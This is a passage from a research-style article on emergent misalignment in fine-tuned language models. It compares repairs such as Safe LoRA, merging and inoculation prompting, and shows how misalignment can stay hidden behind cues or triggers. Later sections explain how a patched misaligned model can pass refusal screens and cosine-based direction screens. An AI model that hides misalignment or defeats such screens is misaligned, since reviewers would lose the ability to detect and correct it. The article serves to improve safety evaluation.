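| No patch | 4.01 / 51.60 | 25.29 / 22.73 | 19.75 / 51.73 | 26.25 / 16.83 |
| 0.1 | 4.13 / 50.05 | 26.67 / 21.80 | 20.04 / 53.43 | 25.79 / 16.43 |
| 0.2 | 4.09 / 54.87 | 27.96 / 20.13 | 16.88 / 54.97 | 26.83 / 18.27 |
| 0.3 | 2.17 / 33.73 | 19.67 / 9.57 | 5.83 / 33.13 | 15.58 / 5.57 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 / 26.58 | 3.46 / 1.05 | 2.21 / 10.21 | 5.46 / 4.20 |
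| 0.5 | 0.54 / 22.33 | 2.71 / 0.73 | 0.92 / 3.48 | 2.62 / 4.05 |
| Original model | 0.08 / 2.96 | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.23 | 0.08 / 1.90 |

With τ at 0.1, the patch presumably edited few or no layers. The general rates still moved by up to 1.4 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

At 0.3, the patch removed only part of the emergent misalignment, and how much it removed depended heavily on the data. It removed 70% from the medical model, 46% from the code model, 41% from the security model and 22% from the legal model. The patched legal model still gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of general questions.

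At 0.5, most of the emergent misalignment was gone from all four models. The legal model's remaining rate of 2.71% is small but still more than 30 times the original model's. It is also higher than the legal model's in-domain rate of 0.73%, so testing only on legal questions would have made the model look almost fully repaired.

So Safe LoRA can leave emergent misalignment in place or remove most of it, depending on τ, as the algebra suggested.

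### Repairing the model or undoing its fine-tuning

The in-domain rates suggest that a strong projection just undoes the fine-tuning rather than correcting the model's persona. At 0.5, the legal and medical models had lost nearly all of the behaviour they were trained on, and the security model had lost most of it.

The code model looks like an exception, because the judge still counted 22.33% of its in-domain answers as misaligned. Much of that 22.33% may come from fine-tuning on code in general, or from how the judge scores code, since the judge also counted 14.64% of answers as misaligned when the model had been trained on *secure* code.

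Emergent misalignment can be removed with less loss of the trained behaviour than this. Kaczér and colleagues also tested defences that act during training. One was a KL penalty, which penalises the model for assigning different probabilities to answers than the original model does. Another was interleaving, which mixed in ordinary, benign examples equal to 5% of the training data. The table uses the same format as the one above.

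| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA, τ = 0.5 | 0.54 / 22.33 | 2.71 / 0.73 | 0.92 / 3.48 | 2.62 / 4.05 |
| KL penalty, strength 0.1 | 0.38 / 25.69 | 2.21 / 8.73 | 1.58 / 35.77 | 2.04 / 6.57 |
| Interleaving, 5% | 0.58 / 51.69 | 2.33 / 21.20 | 4.42 / 52.00 | 1.38 / 17.23 |

Interleaving reduced emergent misalignment to similar levels on three of the four datasets, and left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged on all of them. A model can evidently learn to give bad legal advice without becoming broadly misaligned. In the legal model, Safe LoRA removed both the bad advice and the broad misalignment, as one would expect if it mainly shrinks the update.

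Interleaving needs access to the training run, so it isn't a patch. It also produced more incoherence than Safe LoRA. Between 13% and 26% of the interleaved models' general answers were incoherent, compared with at most 1.5% for Safe LoRA at 0.5. The original model's rate was 1.08%, so the low rate after Safe LoRA is another sign that the patched models were close to the original.

Losing a skill for giving harmful legal advice matters only because the cosine test cannot distinguish harmful updates from useful ones, so a developer with a benign task could lose the skill they trained the model to learn. How much they would lose probably depends on how far the task departs from what the model already does. The KL penalty also keeps a model near its starting point, but it is only an analogy for Safe LoRA, which edits the weights after training. On algebra problems with the meanings of the operators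 swapped, models trained with the penalty scored 0% or 1%, compared with 30% to 38% for ordinary fine-tuning. On questions about Faroese texts, the penalty did no harm, and the score rose from 41.60% to 44.55%.

### Correcting for incoherent answers

Fine-tuning on harmful data made many answers incoherent, and Safe LoRA also reversed this. In the legal model, the incoherent share of general answers fell from 22.67% to 4.25% at a threshold of 0.3. Incoherent answers cannot count as misaligned, but some can once a patch makes them coherent. The raw rates might therefore understate how much the patch helped.

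Whether they do depends on the denominator of the misalignment rate. The legal model's rates fit whole numbers of answers out of 2,400, or 100 for each of the 24 prompts. Before the patch, 607 answers were misaligned (25.29%) and 544 were incoherent (22.67%). The researchers must have divided by all answers, because no whole number out of the 1,856 coherent answers gives 25.29%. The closest are 469, which gives 25.27%, and 470, which gives 25.32%.

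One can then recalculate the rate among coherent answers:

- Before the patch: 607 / (2,400 − 544) = 32.7%
- After the patch: 472 / (2,400 − 102) = 20.5%

By this measure, Safe LoRA removed 37% of the legal model's emergent misalignment rather than 22%. The same correction explains why the legal model seemed to get worse at a threshold of 0.2 in the first table. Its raw misalignment rate rose from 25.29% to 27.96%, but its rate among coherent answers fell slightly, from 32.7% to 31.3%.

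The next table applies the correction to all four models at 0.3. The reductions come from the unrounded rates.

| Training data | General: before | General: after | Reduction | In-domain: before | In-domain: after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5.0% | 2.2% | 55% | 57.7% | 34.5% | 40% |
| Legal | 32.7% | 20.5% | 37% | 33.4% | 10.3% | 69% |
| Medical | 22.2% | 5.9% | 73% | 76.2% | 33.9% | 56% |
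| Security | 32.6% | 16.2% | 50% | 29.9% | 5.9% | 80% |

The correction makes Safe LoRA look better everywhere, but at this threshold a large part of the emergent misalignment remains in every model. The correction also doesn't change which kind of misalignment fell more in each model. The broad misalignment fell by a larger share than the narrow behaviour in the code and medical models, and by a smaller share in the legal and security models.

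The scoring may explain some of this difference. The harmful legal and security answers in the training data were subtle, so the tuned models' in-domain answers may often have scored just under the alignment cutoff of 30. A small improvement would then raise many of those scores above it. But the medical data was subtle too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Rates calculated only from coherent answers also have a weakness, because the patch changes which answers are coherent. The two rates for the legal model therefore describe different sets of answers. In EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues report coherence separately, so readers can see when it changes.

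### Limits of the Safe LoRA test

Kaczér and colleagues did not test whether their models refused harmful requests before or after the patch, and this is the most important missing measurement. If refusals had fully recovered at a threshold τ of 0.3, the legal model would be a clear example of a model that could pass a refusal screen while still broadly misaligned. If refusals recovered only at 0.5, a developer who tuned τ until they recovered would also have removed most of the emergent misalignment. Results from other models can't settle this, because the same threshold selects different numbers of layers in different models.

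Each score also comes from a single training run of one small model. The 2026 version of the paper adds Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which became more misaligned than the 7B model on the same data (40.83% against 25.29% for legal advice). The thresholds that worked for the 7B model therefore might not work for a larger one. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and when the researchers repeated some of the scoring with GPT-4o, the methods kept their order but the absolute scores could shift.

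The 2026 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers only defences that act during training, and its experiments do not include Safe LoRA. It mentions Safe LoRA's projection as related work and notes that the projection is applied after training. Nothing suggests that the researchers withdrew the earlier numbers, but they have not extended them.

In a summary of earlier work, Domingues and colleagues say that defences of this kind, including safety constraints on LoRA, reduce emergent misalignment without removing it completely. That fits the sweep, but they did not test a patch themselves. Even the low rates at 0.5 apply only to the questions asked. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can look aligned on standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt resembles its harmful training data.

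### Edits aimed at the persona

Nadaf tried three other weight edits on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, none of which used a safety vector. Nadaf was trying to find the persona behind emergent misalignment and remove it from the weights after training. To measure the result, Nadaf compared the probabilities the model gave to a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same question. No judge scored written answers from the edited models.

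The first edit was meant to remove the general misalignment but keep the model's ability to portray a bad character on request. That ability fell at least as much as the misalignment did, although the difference between the two drops was within the noise.

In the second, Nadaf subtracted the part of the fine-tuning update that lay in the persona subspace. That part made up only 0.3% of the update's size, and removing it did not reduce the misalignment.

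The third edit removed the persona directions from the matrices that write into the residual stream. Nadaf then added the persona back to the model's activations at increasing strength. It took no more of the persona to produce the misaligned behaviour in the edited model than in the unedited one. When Nadaf extracted the persona again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

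These failures are evidence against the simple repair of finding a bad direction in the activations and deleting it from the weights. They are much weaker evidence about safety vectors. All three edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weight directions, and the resulting directions overlapped with the misalignment direction at about chance level. The fine-tuning updates were concentrated in a different set of weight directions, which Nadaf constrained during training but never edited afterwards.

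Safe LoRA does not require locating the persona, because it acts on the whole update in each layer it edits. That could be why it worked at high thresholds. It is also why Safe LoRA removed the trained behaviour.

### What happens when a misaligned model is merged

Model merging offers more evidence on what weight arithmetic does to emergent misalignment. People merge models to combine their skills without further training, usually by averaging their weight updates. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, took four publicly released misaligned LoRA adapters, trained on bad medical or risky financial advice for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. They mixed each one with a second adapter:

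ΔW(merged) = (1 − λ)ΔW(misaligned) + λΔW(other).

In most experiments, they first rescaled the second adapter so that its update was as large as the first adapter's in every part of the network. They then measured how much misalignment remained, counting only coherent answers.

The amount of broad misalignment that survived depended heavily on the partner adapter. The table shows the percentage that survived with each partner. When both adapters were misaligned, the baseline was a weighted average of their misalignment rates.

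| Model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89 | 91 | 83 | 96 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | 78 | 62 | 37 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92 | 86 | 88 | 83 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner | 77 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 |

For each model, one misaligned adapter was medical and the other financial. Both were broadly misaligned, so the misalignment survived when they were merged. Merging a misaligned adapter in equal parts with a benign one eliminated almost all of the misalignment.

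Broad misalignment also declined faster than the narrow behaviour. In the Qwen medical model at λ = 0.4, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the misaligned answers to medical questions. Across the four adapters and seven mixing weights, broad misalignment fell significantly further than the narrow behaviour in 22 of 28 cases, and the narrow behaviour fell significantly further in none. Using a mathematics or retrieval adapter as the partner did not reverse this pattern, nor did changing the judge's cutoffs.

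Zhou and Rodolà conclude that someone who merges a suspicious adapter into a benign mixture and then checks for broad misalignment may find none, even though the model still gives harmful advice in the adapter's field. The legal model in the Safe LoRA test showed the opposite pattern, with its legal answers recovering before its general ones. An evaluator therefore can't rely on only general questions or only questions from the model's field.

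The two studies agree better on medical advice, where broad misalignment fell further in both. They define in-domain behaviour differently, which limits the comparison. Kaczér and colleagues used held-out questions from the training data. Zhou and Rodolà moved the eight standard questions into a medical or financial setting, for example by asking what to do when bored in a hospital.

### Why the broad misalignment fades first

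Zhou and Rodolà tested whether broad misalignment fades first because it depends on many small weight changes that merging washes out. They kept only some entries of a misaligned update, without adding a second adapter. Keeping the largest quarter of the entries in the Qwen medical update preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow behaviour, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. The large entries therefore matter most for both behaviours.

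The narrow behaviour seems to be encoded more redundantly than the broad misalignment. It always survived better across random subsets of different sizes. With a random 75% of the entries, for instance, the Qwen model kept 67% of the narrow behaviour but only 48% of the broad misalignment.

This looks relevant to RESTA's optional DARE step, which randomly drops parts of the task update. But DARE also rescales what remains, which seems to matter. When Zhou and Rodolà used DARE as a merging rule, it preserved about as much broad misalignment as plain averaging. At λ = 0.2, for example, 56% survived in the Qwen model with DARE and 55% with plain averaging. The DARE step is therefore unlikely to remove much emergent misalignment by itself.

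Shrinking the misaligned update without adding anything also weakened the broad misalignment before the narrow behaviour. Safe LoRA probably shrinks the update severely in the layers it edits. If it shrank every layer evenly, we would expect the broad misalignment to disappear first in all four of Kaczér and colleagues' models, but it did so in only two. Editing only some layers may have a less predictable effect than shrinking all of them evenly, or results for legal and security advice may differ from those for the medical and financial advice in the merging study.

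### Adding a safety vector remains untested

No published experiment appears to have tested a RESTA-style safety vector, or a newer patch such as Zhou and colleagues' LSSF, on an emergently misaligned model. *EnchTable*'s method uses no information about the model that will receive its vector, so the vector can't be fitted to the persona that a particular harmful dataset produced.

Lowet and Kurzeja tested their constitutional adapter, the nearest safety method, only on ordinary chat models. They contrast it with RESTA and Safe LoRA, which they think only move around alignment that a model already had. Restoring that alignment might be enough to fix emergent misalignment if the vector captures the relevant part of it, because the original chat model was not broadly misaligned.

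One result from the merging study comes closer to a direct test, although the researchers did not intend it as one. Unlike RESTA, averaging weakens the misaligned update as well as adding to it. At λ = 0.1, however, the misaligned update keeps 90% of its strength, so the merge is almost a pure addition. When Zhou and Rodolà mixed in 10% of the retrieval adapter without rescaling it, both the broad misalignment and the narrow harmful behaviour disappeared. A 10% share of a size-matched benign adapter left more than three-quarters of the broad misalignment in place.

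Adding the right weights can therefore eliminate emergent misalignment, at least on the standard questions, while nearly all of the harmful update is still in the model. This rules out the strongest version of the algebraic argument against RESTA, that a patch must leave the misaligned behaviour in place if it leaves the harmful update there. However, the retrieval adapter was not a safety vector and did not preserve the trained behaviour, as RESTA is supposed to, and the experiment did not measure refusals.

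## How to tell masked misalignment from removed misalignment

In the merging study, mixing in 10% of a retrieval adapter eliminated misaligned answers to the standard questions, although nearly all of the harmful update was still in the weights. The standard questions can't show whether the misalignment is gone or would still appear with other prompts.

Four tests together can do better. A researcher can ask the standard open-ended questions, ask them again with cues from the harmful training data, train the model further to see how easily the misalignment returns, and measure the model's activations. Misalignment is masked if it is absent on the standard questions but present on other inputs. It is weakened if it is rarer than before the repair but still more common than in the original model. It is removed if the repaired model matches the original on all four tests. One would expect roughly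 these results:

| | Standard questions | Questions with cues | Further harmful training | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Like the original | Much worse than the original | Misalignment returns quickly | Shift reappears with the cue |
| Weakened | Better than before the repair | Better than before, worse than the original | Misalignment may return quickly | Shift partly reversed |
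| Removed | Like the original | Like the original | No faster than in the original | Like a model with harmless training in the same field |

A repair can also weaken most of the misalignment and mask what is left.

### What the standard questions can miss

The usual evaluation collects 100 answers to each of eight questions. If none of the 800 answers is misaligned, the true rate is probably below about 0.4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, assuming the answers are independent). The test can therefore rule out frequent misalignment on prompts like these eight, but not misalignment that is rare or that depends on the kind of prompt.

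That dependence can be strong. Dubiński and colleagues recount that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their work was graded. Misalignment fell to zero in chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Adding cues from the harmful data

In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues systematically studied conditional misalignment, their term for misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains cues from the harmful training data. They tested three common ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment: mixing the harmful data with benign data, retraining on benign data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable.

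For models trained on insecure code, their main cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The prompt contains no request for harmful content. The table gives GPT-4o's rates of misaligned answers to the eight questions, with and without the cue.

| Training | Standard questions | With the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | Near zero | 0% |
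| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | Near zero | 0.41% |

Both repairs left conditional misalignment. Under the coding prompt, a quarter of the answers were misaligned after mixed training, compared with about one in 240 after retraining.

The mixed models are a clear case of masking. Making just a tenth of the data benign was enough for them to look aligned on the standard questions. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern with higher rates of misalignment, at most 2.1% without the cue and 43.3% with it when 90% of the data was insecure code. The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was just a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

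The retrained GPT-4o is a much weaker case. The researchers trained three copies and took 800 answers from each, so the 0.41% rate with the cue is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400. The rate without the cue was about a tenth of that, or roughly one answer. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real. But most of the misaligned answers seem to have come from two of the eight questions.

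Retraining also greatly reduced the misalignment that the coding prompt brought out. In the mixed models, the cued rate rose with the share of insecure code, so a model trained only on insecure code would presumably have started at 25% or more. On that assumption, retraining eliminated at least 98% of the cued misalignment. Retraining therefore weakened the misalignment and masked a small remainder. Cued misalignment also persisted in GPT-4.1, in a model retrained on Alpaca, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 benign chats.

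The topic of a prompt can be a cue, as well as the format of the answer. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The rate was 4.3% when a user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a truthfulness test that didn't mention the sea.

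### Cues that are hard to guess

The third method, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during harmful training to make the bad behaviour unsurprising. The developer leaves that prompt out at deployment, and most of the misalignment usually disappears.

Dubiński and colleagues found that other system prompts could bring misalignment back. GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code gave misaligned answers when told to be honest or truth-seeking, although these benign prompts did not make the original model or a model trained on secure code misaligned. Across the prompts they tried, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers up to 31% of the time.

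In a stranger example, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to take on the persona of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time when a question had the same formatting as the training data. Inoculation with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying mostly prevented this. When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate was nearly 100%. The rate was also substantial with the opposite instruction, never to adopt any unexpected characters, although it varied a lot between training runs.

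Some kinds of training produced less conditional misalignment. Under the original inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, and 21.6% of the time after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced conditional misalignment.

If even one cue brings back the misalignment, that proves the repair masked it, but testing many cues without bringing it back is only moderate evidence of removal. A developer who patches their own model can build cues from its training data. Someone who downloads a derivative usually doesn't have that data, and Dubiński and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to guess the right cues.

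### Could a patch mask misalignment?

All three methods use training, which can teach a model to behave differently in different contexts. Training on a mixture of insecure code and benign chat practically requires this, because the target answers are bad for coding requests and good for everything else. A safety-vector patch instead makes one fixed change to the weights, which the developer computes without specifying different behavior for coding prompts and other prompts.

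A fixed change can still mask misalignment if the model starts further from the threshold for good behaviour on cued prompts. The following toy example uses GPT-4o's measured misalignment rates of 20% on the standard questions and 65% on versions that resembled coding tasks. Everything else in it is invented.

Suppose each answer's misalignment score is the average for that kind of prompt plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. An answer is misaligned if its score is above zero. Averages of −0.84 for ordinary prompts and 0.39 for cued prompts give the two starting rates. A patch then lowers every score by the same amount.

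| Reduction in every score | Ordinary prompts | Cued prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 65% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 0.4% |

If the patch lowered every prompt's score by 2, a developer who collected 800 answers to ordinary questions would expect about two misaligned ones and might call the model repaired. With cues added to the questions, the developer would expect about 43, because the cued prompts had higher scores before the patch.

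The last row of the toy example resembles the retrained GPT-4o, so the little misalignment that remains with the coding prompt could come from a general reduction that didn't go quite far enough. The mixed models don't fit this explanation, because a uniform reduction that left 27% on cued prompts would leave about 3% on ordinary ones, and these models were below 0.4%. They probably learned to behave differently depending on context. This comparison is rough, partly because the 65% came from a different coding format.

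The retrained model is therefore the better analogy for patches, and the more reassuring one. But a real patch wouldn't lower every score equally. If fine-tuning stored the response to coding cues in weights that the patch barely affects, the gap between cued and ordinary prompts could grow.

The merging study comes closest to a cue test of a fixed weight edit, because its in-domain questions were the eight standard questions moved into a medical or financial setting, much like the questions about fishing trips. Misalignment faded faster on the standard versions, so a fixed edit can leave more misalignment on prompts that resemble the training data. But some of the remaining misaligned answers may just have been bad medical advice, so the result doesn't show that a medical cue brings back the full range of misaligned behaviour.

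Nadaf also tried a trigger prompt, similar to an inoculation prompt, on a model whose weights had been edited to remove the persona directions. The prompt raised the model's preference for misaligned answers past the level Nadaf had set as a sign that misalignment had returned. However, this was a single measurement of answer probabilities, and the edit had not worked well even without the prompt. The Safe LoRA experiments, which reduced emergent misalignment at high thresholds, did not include the standard questions with added cues.

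### How easily the misalignment returns

If misalignment has been removed rather than masked, bringing it back should be at least as hard as creating it was. Most of the evidence so far is instead about how easily benign training makes misalignment disappear.

A misaligned model can often be realigned with little data. The published version of OpenAI's paper on persona features reports that a few hundred benign samples are enough. The samples need not come from the same field as the harmful data. When Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code GPT-4o on correct health advice, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned after 35 training steps of four examples each. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports similar results for three open-weight models, with low misalignment after most kinds of realignment data, whatever their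 relation to the original harmful data.

A GPT-4o model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than a copy retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original field may reverse the harmful training, while data from another field mainly suppresses the spread of its effects. On a broader set of tests, some misaligned behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps of retraining.

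*An Emergent Mirage* tested whether the misalignment could come back. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

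According to the paper's abstract, the rapid realignment also largely disappeared after this correction. The results are less clear on that point, because the caption of the relevant figure still describes realignment soon after the lengths were matched. The loss of the apparent immunity is the firmer finding, and Nadaf interprets the paper the same way. Nadaf also points out that the length difference was in safe answers generated for this experiment, so it doesn't show that the same problem affected OpenAI's results.

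Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured how fast misalignment returns. They started from base models with brief instruction training and put them through three stages:

1. They trained copies on misaligned answers for different numbers of steps.
2. They trained each copy on benign answers and picked the checkpoint whose misalignment score was closest to its starting level.
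3. They trained those checkpoints on the misaligned answers again.

The copies with more misaligned training in the first stage became misaligned faster in the third, even though their scores were about the same when that stage began. A few steps of harmful training fully restored the misalignment, so by the definition used here, the benign training had not removed it.

Their explanation is that two models can give misaligned answers equally rarely but differ in what those rare answers look like. Let p₊ be the probabilities of each possible next word in answers that turn out aligned, p₋ the same probabilities in answers that turn out misaligned, and q the probabilities in the new training data. In a simplified version of their theory, the data push the alignment score up or down in proportion to

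(p₊ − p₋) · q.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose every harmful training answer starts with the same word, and the model's aligned answers never do. In a model with no harmful training, 10% of the rare misaligned answers start with that word, so the push is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. In a model that has seen the data before, 80% of them do, and the push is −0.8. The second model moves towards misalignment eight times as fast, although an evaluation would have given both the same score. (The full theory includes a second force, which pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour.)

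The experiments support the predicted pattern but don't measure these quantities directly. Retraining models on safe answers or on positive film reviews produced the same effect, so faster relearning may be a general property of fine-tuning.

This isn't universal, however. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put Llama-3.1 through repeated rounds of misalignment and realignment. With some datasets, each round of harmful training left the model less unsafe than the previous harmful round had, and each round of realignment left it more unsafe than the previous realignment had, until the two scores converged. The study measured unsafe answers, not emergent misalignment, but it shows that a model's training history can also make the model harder to change.

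No one appears to have run a return test on a patched model that was emergently misaligned. The algebra suggests that the result would depend on the patch. RESTA leaves the harmful update in place, so further training might only have to overcome the added vector. Safe LoRA at a high threshold produces a model close to the original, so misaligning it should take about as long as misaligning the original did. The test needs the original model as a control because harmful training would misalign that model too. Only if the patched model became misaligned faster than the original would the result suggest that the patch had left some of the misalignment in place.

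A patched model might also relapse during harmless training. Huang and colleagues found that models trained on less varied safety data lost their safety faster, even when they were later fine-tuned on Alpaca, a harmless dataset. The least varied safety dataset used a fixed template for its safe responses. TRACE trains its patch on a single stock refusal, so its effect on refusals might be similarly fragile if a user fine-tuned the patched model again.

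Nadaf tested whether misalignment would return by adding the persona back to the model's activations, which requires no further training. The edited model needed no larger dose of the persona than the unedited one, and its response to higher doses was 1.21 times as steep.

### Measuring what is left inside the model

Activations can change before behaviour does. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data and tracked the "toxic persona" feature, which most strongly controlled misalignment in their models. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only once the bad share was somewhere between 25% and 75%. The feature was also more active in a model they trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% too, but it was more deceptive in other evaluations.

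A remaining shift in activations doesn't always mean remaining misalignment. For example, in an experiment posted online in August 2026, a researcher trained copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, with and without inoculation prompts, and measured how far each had moved along a misalignment direction. The copy trained without an inoculation prompt gave misaligned answers to 37.4% of non-medical questions. A copy inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt did so for 3.6%, about the same as the original model.

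With no system prompt, the inoculated copy's internals also looked fairly normal. They were closer to the original model's than those of a copy trained on *correct* medical advice. With the inoculation prompt restored, they moved to about halfway between those of the correct-advice copy and the misaligned one. Most of the apparent internal repair therefore depended on the prompt being absent. A researcher who measures a patched model only on ordinary questions could likewise mistake masked misalignment for removed misalignment.

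The copy tuned on correct medical advice had moved 61% of the way from the original model to the misaligned one, yet only 4.0% of its answers were misaligned. Much of the "misalignment" direction must therefore have reflected medical training in general. A patched medical model could keep a large shift along such a direction and still be aligned, so it should be compared with a model tuned on good answers in the same field.

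The experiment also shows why cue tests need the original model as a control. With its training prompt restored, the inoculated copy gave misaligned answers to 36.8% of the standard questions, but the original model did so for 39.7% under the same prompt. In another copy, trained with neutral facts as its system prompts, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 22.6% when one of those facts was restored, while the original model's rate stayed at 0.2%. Only the second result is evidence that the cue brought back something learned from the harmful data. These results all come from one small model and one dataset.

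Misalignment can also move to features that the researcher isn't measuring. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 features in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and reduce misalignment. They fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice, adding a penalty whenever training pushed those features in the misaligned direction. The strongest penalty in their main test cut misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. A more moderate penalty on the same features reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six fields, with much less incoherence.

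These results came from a single pass through the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one didn't prevent this. But the misalignment disappeared when the researchers replaced that layer's activations with the original model's during answer generation. The signal was therefore already present at that layer, probably in features outside the chosen 20. A new search found other features there that could control misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it consistently lower.

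This shows that a check of known features can become unreliable when an intervention targets those features. The harmful training never stopped, so the result doesn't show that a repaired model will relapse by itself. To test a patch, researchers should measure the old misalignment direction and also look for new differences between the patched and original models.

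## How a patched model can pass refusal and direction screens

People who check models uploaded to a public repository usually see only the finished weights. They may not know what data a derivative was trained on or whether someone has patched it. They can't question every upload at length, so they need a quick screen to decide which models to examine closely. The risk is a false pass, where the screen clears a misaligned model.

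### How a refusal screen scores a model

A refusal screen sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests and counts how often it complies. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues, and judged the responses with Llama Guard, a small safety classifier. Ordinary adapters for Llama-3.2-3B complied with 11.2% of the requests on average, while adapters trained to prefer the more harmful of two answers complied with 26.6%. A reviewer could set a cutoff of 20%, between the two averages.

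Paul also trained adapters to prefer the less *helpful* of two answers. These complied with 15.3% of HEx-PHI prompts on average, below that cutoff, because HEx-PHI doesn't measure helpfulness. An emergently misaligned model could likewise pass if HEx-PHI doesn't measure the ways it is misaligned.

The judge can also be wrong. Llama Guard rated 99.4% of responses from another group of adapters unsafe, but the responses were gibberish, and GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 of them. Llama Guard also missed a few responses from the most heavily trained harmful adapter. In two of them, the model declined the request and then offered related help towards the same goal.

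A well-meant patch improves the refusal score by design. RESTA reverses the effect of training on unsafe answers to harmful questions, and TRACE trains its patch to give a stock refusal. A developer will probably also use the refusal rate to set the patch's strength. A reviewer who then measures that rate again mostly confirms that the patch increased refusals. A developer who has never heard of emergent misalignment could therefore, in good faith, upload a model that passes the refusal screen but is still misaligned.

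### How a direction screen works

A direction screen looks for signs of misalignment inside the model. The version that uses activations has four steps:

1. Choose a reference direction m of length 1, for example the difference between a known misaligned model's average activations and the original model's.
2. Run the original model and the uploaded derivative on the same neutral prompts, and average each model's activations at one layer.
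3. Subtract the original's average from the derivative's to get the shift d.
4. Compute the score d·m, and flag the derivative if the score exceeds a threshold set on models known to be aligned or misaligned.

The weight-based version needs no prompts. The reviewer subtracts the original weights from the derivative model's to get the total update, then compares it with a reference update from a model known to be misaligned. The comparison can be a projection, as in step 4, or a cosine similarity, which does not depend on the update's size.

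The next example uses invented numbers and three weight directions. The first is the reference direction. Misaligned behaviour equals 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second. The third direction affects only refusals. The screen flags a projection onto the reference direction above 1 or a cosine with it above 0.5.

| Edit to the fine-tuned model | Total update | Projection | Cosine | Misaligned behaviour |
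|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4, 0) | 3 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| Add a refusal vector | (3, 4, 12) | 3 | 0.23 | 5.0 |
| Project out the reference direction | (0, 4, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Shrink the update to a tenth | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The refusal vector leaves the misaligned behaviour unchanged. The projection stays at 3, so a screen based on it still works. But the vector makes the total update longer without changing the misaligned part, so the cosine falls below its threshold and a reviewer who used only the cosine would clear the model.

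Projecting out the reference direction brings both scores to zero but leaves 64% of the misaligned behaviour. Adding a safety vector of (−3, 0, 0) would do the same. The reference direction captured only part of what made the model misaligned, and the edit removed only that part.

Shrinking the update removes most of the misalignment and lowers the projection. The cosine stays at 0.60, so a screen based on it wrongly flags the model. A strong Safe LoRA edit might produce the same pattern if it mostly shrinks the update.

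A patch that only restores refusals should often leave a projection score high. The greater danger is a patch that overlaps with the reference direction more than with the rest of the misalignment, because it could lower the score more than it reduces the misalignment. How often real patches do this is unknown. A real network's behaviour also isn't a linear function of its weights.

### What activation screens have caught

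The toxic-persona feature that OpenAI found in GPT-4o is the best-known candidate for such a screen. The change in its activity perfectly separated the aligned fine-tunes from the misaligned ones that Wang and colleagues examined, and they could measure it with just one prompt. But they picked the feature out of 2.1 million partly because it had become more active in nine misaligned models, so the test wasn't fully independent. They also knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and their fine-tuning was brief.

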